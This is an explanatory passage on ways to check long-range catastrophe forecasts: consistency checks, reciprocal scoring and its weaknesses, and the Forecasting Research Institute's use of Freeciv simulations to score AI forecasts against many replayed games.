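A consistency check finds forecasts that can't all be right. Suppose someone gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a 20% chance of some warning sign, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if the sign appears. The last two numbers imply at least a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, which contradicts the first. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 conditional forecasts, about 2% of the total, for incoherence.

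One sceptic found a subtler inconsistency in their own forecast. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. Someone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, so the sceptic increased theirs tenfold.

Consistency checks are quick, and an AI system can answer thousands of related questions for them. Using them to judge forecasters means assuming that more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. That may be true on average, but it can't settle this dispute, because a forecaster could estimate either 0.12% or 20% and still be perfectly consistent.

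Reciprocal scoring scores each forecaster on how closely she matches the median forecast of a separate group answering the same question, so the score is available immediately, without waiting for the outcome. If the other group is careful and has the same evidence, and she knows nothing else about its views, her best guess at its answer is her own best guess at the truth, so she has a reason to think hard and report honestly.

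That assumption fails when the two sides know each other's positions. Suppose a concerned forecaster believes the risk is 20% but expects a panel of superforecasters to say 0.12%. If her penalty is the squared distance from the panel's answer, she would receive a penalty of about 0.04 for reporting honestly and none for copying the panel. The choice of panel would determine which side wins. AI systems trained on much the same text might also predict each other's answers very well while making the same mistakes.

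### Simulated worlds

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is trying another approach with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can save a game, ask an AI system what will happen, and then run the game from that point many times. With 1,000 runs, they can estimate the probability of an event to within about three percentage points and score the forecast against that estimate instead of a single outcome. They can also load the same save, change one decision and run the game again to see the effect of that decision.

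Researchers could also use the game to test the effect of delay, by asking for forecasts 10 and 300 turns ahead and measuring how quickly accuracy falls.

This assumes that moving from ordinary questions to conditional, causal or distant ones reduces forecasters' accuracy about as much in the game as in the real world. Alexander sees no obvious reason why the loss should differ, and that is a reasonable starting point for conditional and causal questions. The assumption is much less safe for forecasts of the distant future. The rules of Freeciv don't change during a game, and an AI system may have learned them from its training text, whereas the dispute about 2100 is largely about technology that nobody has built yet.
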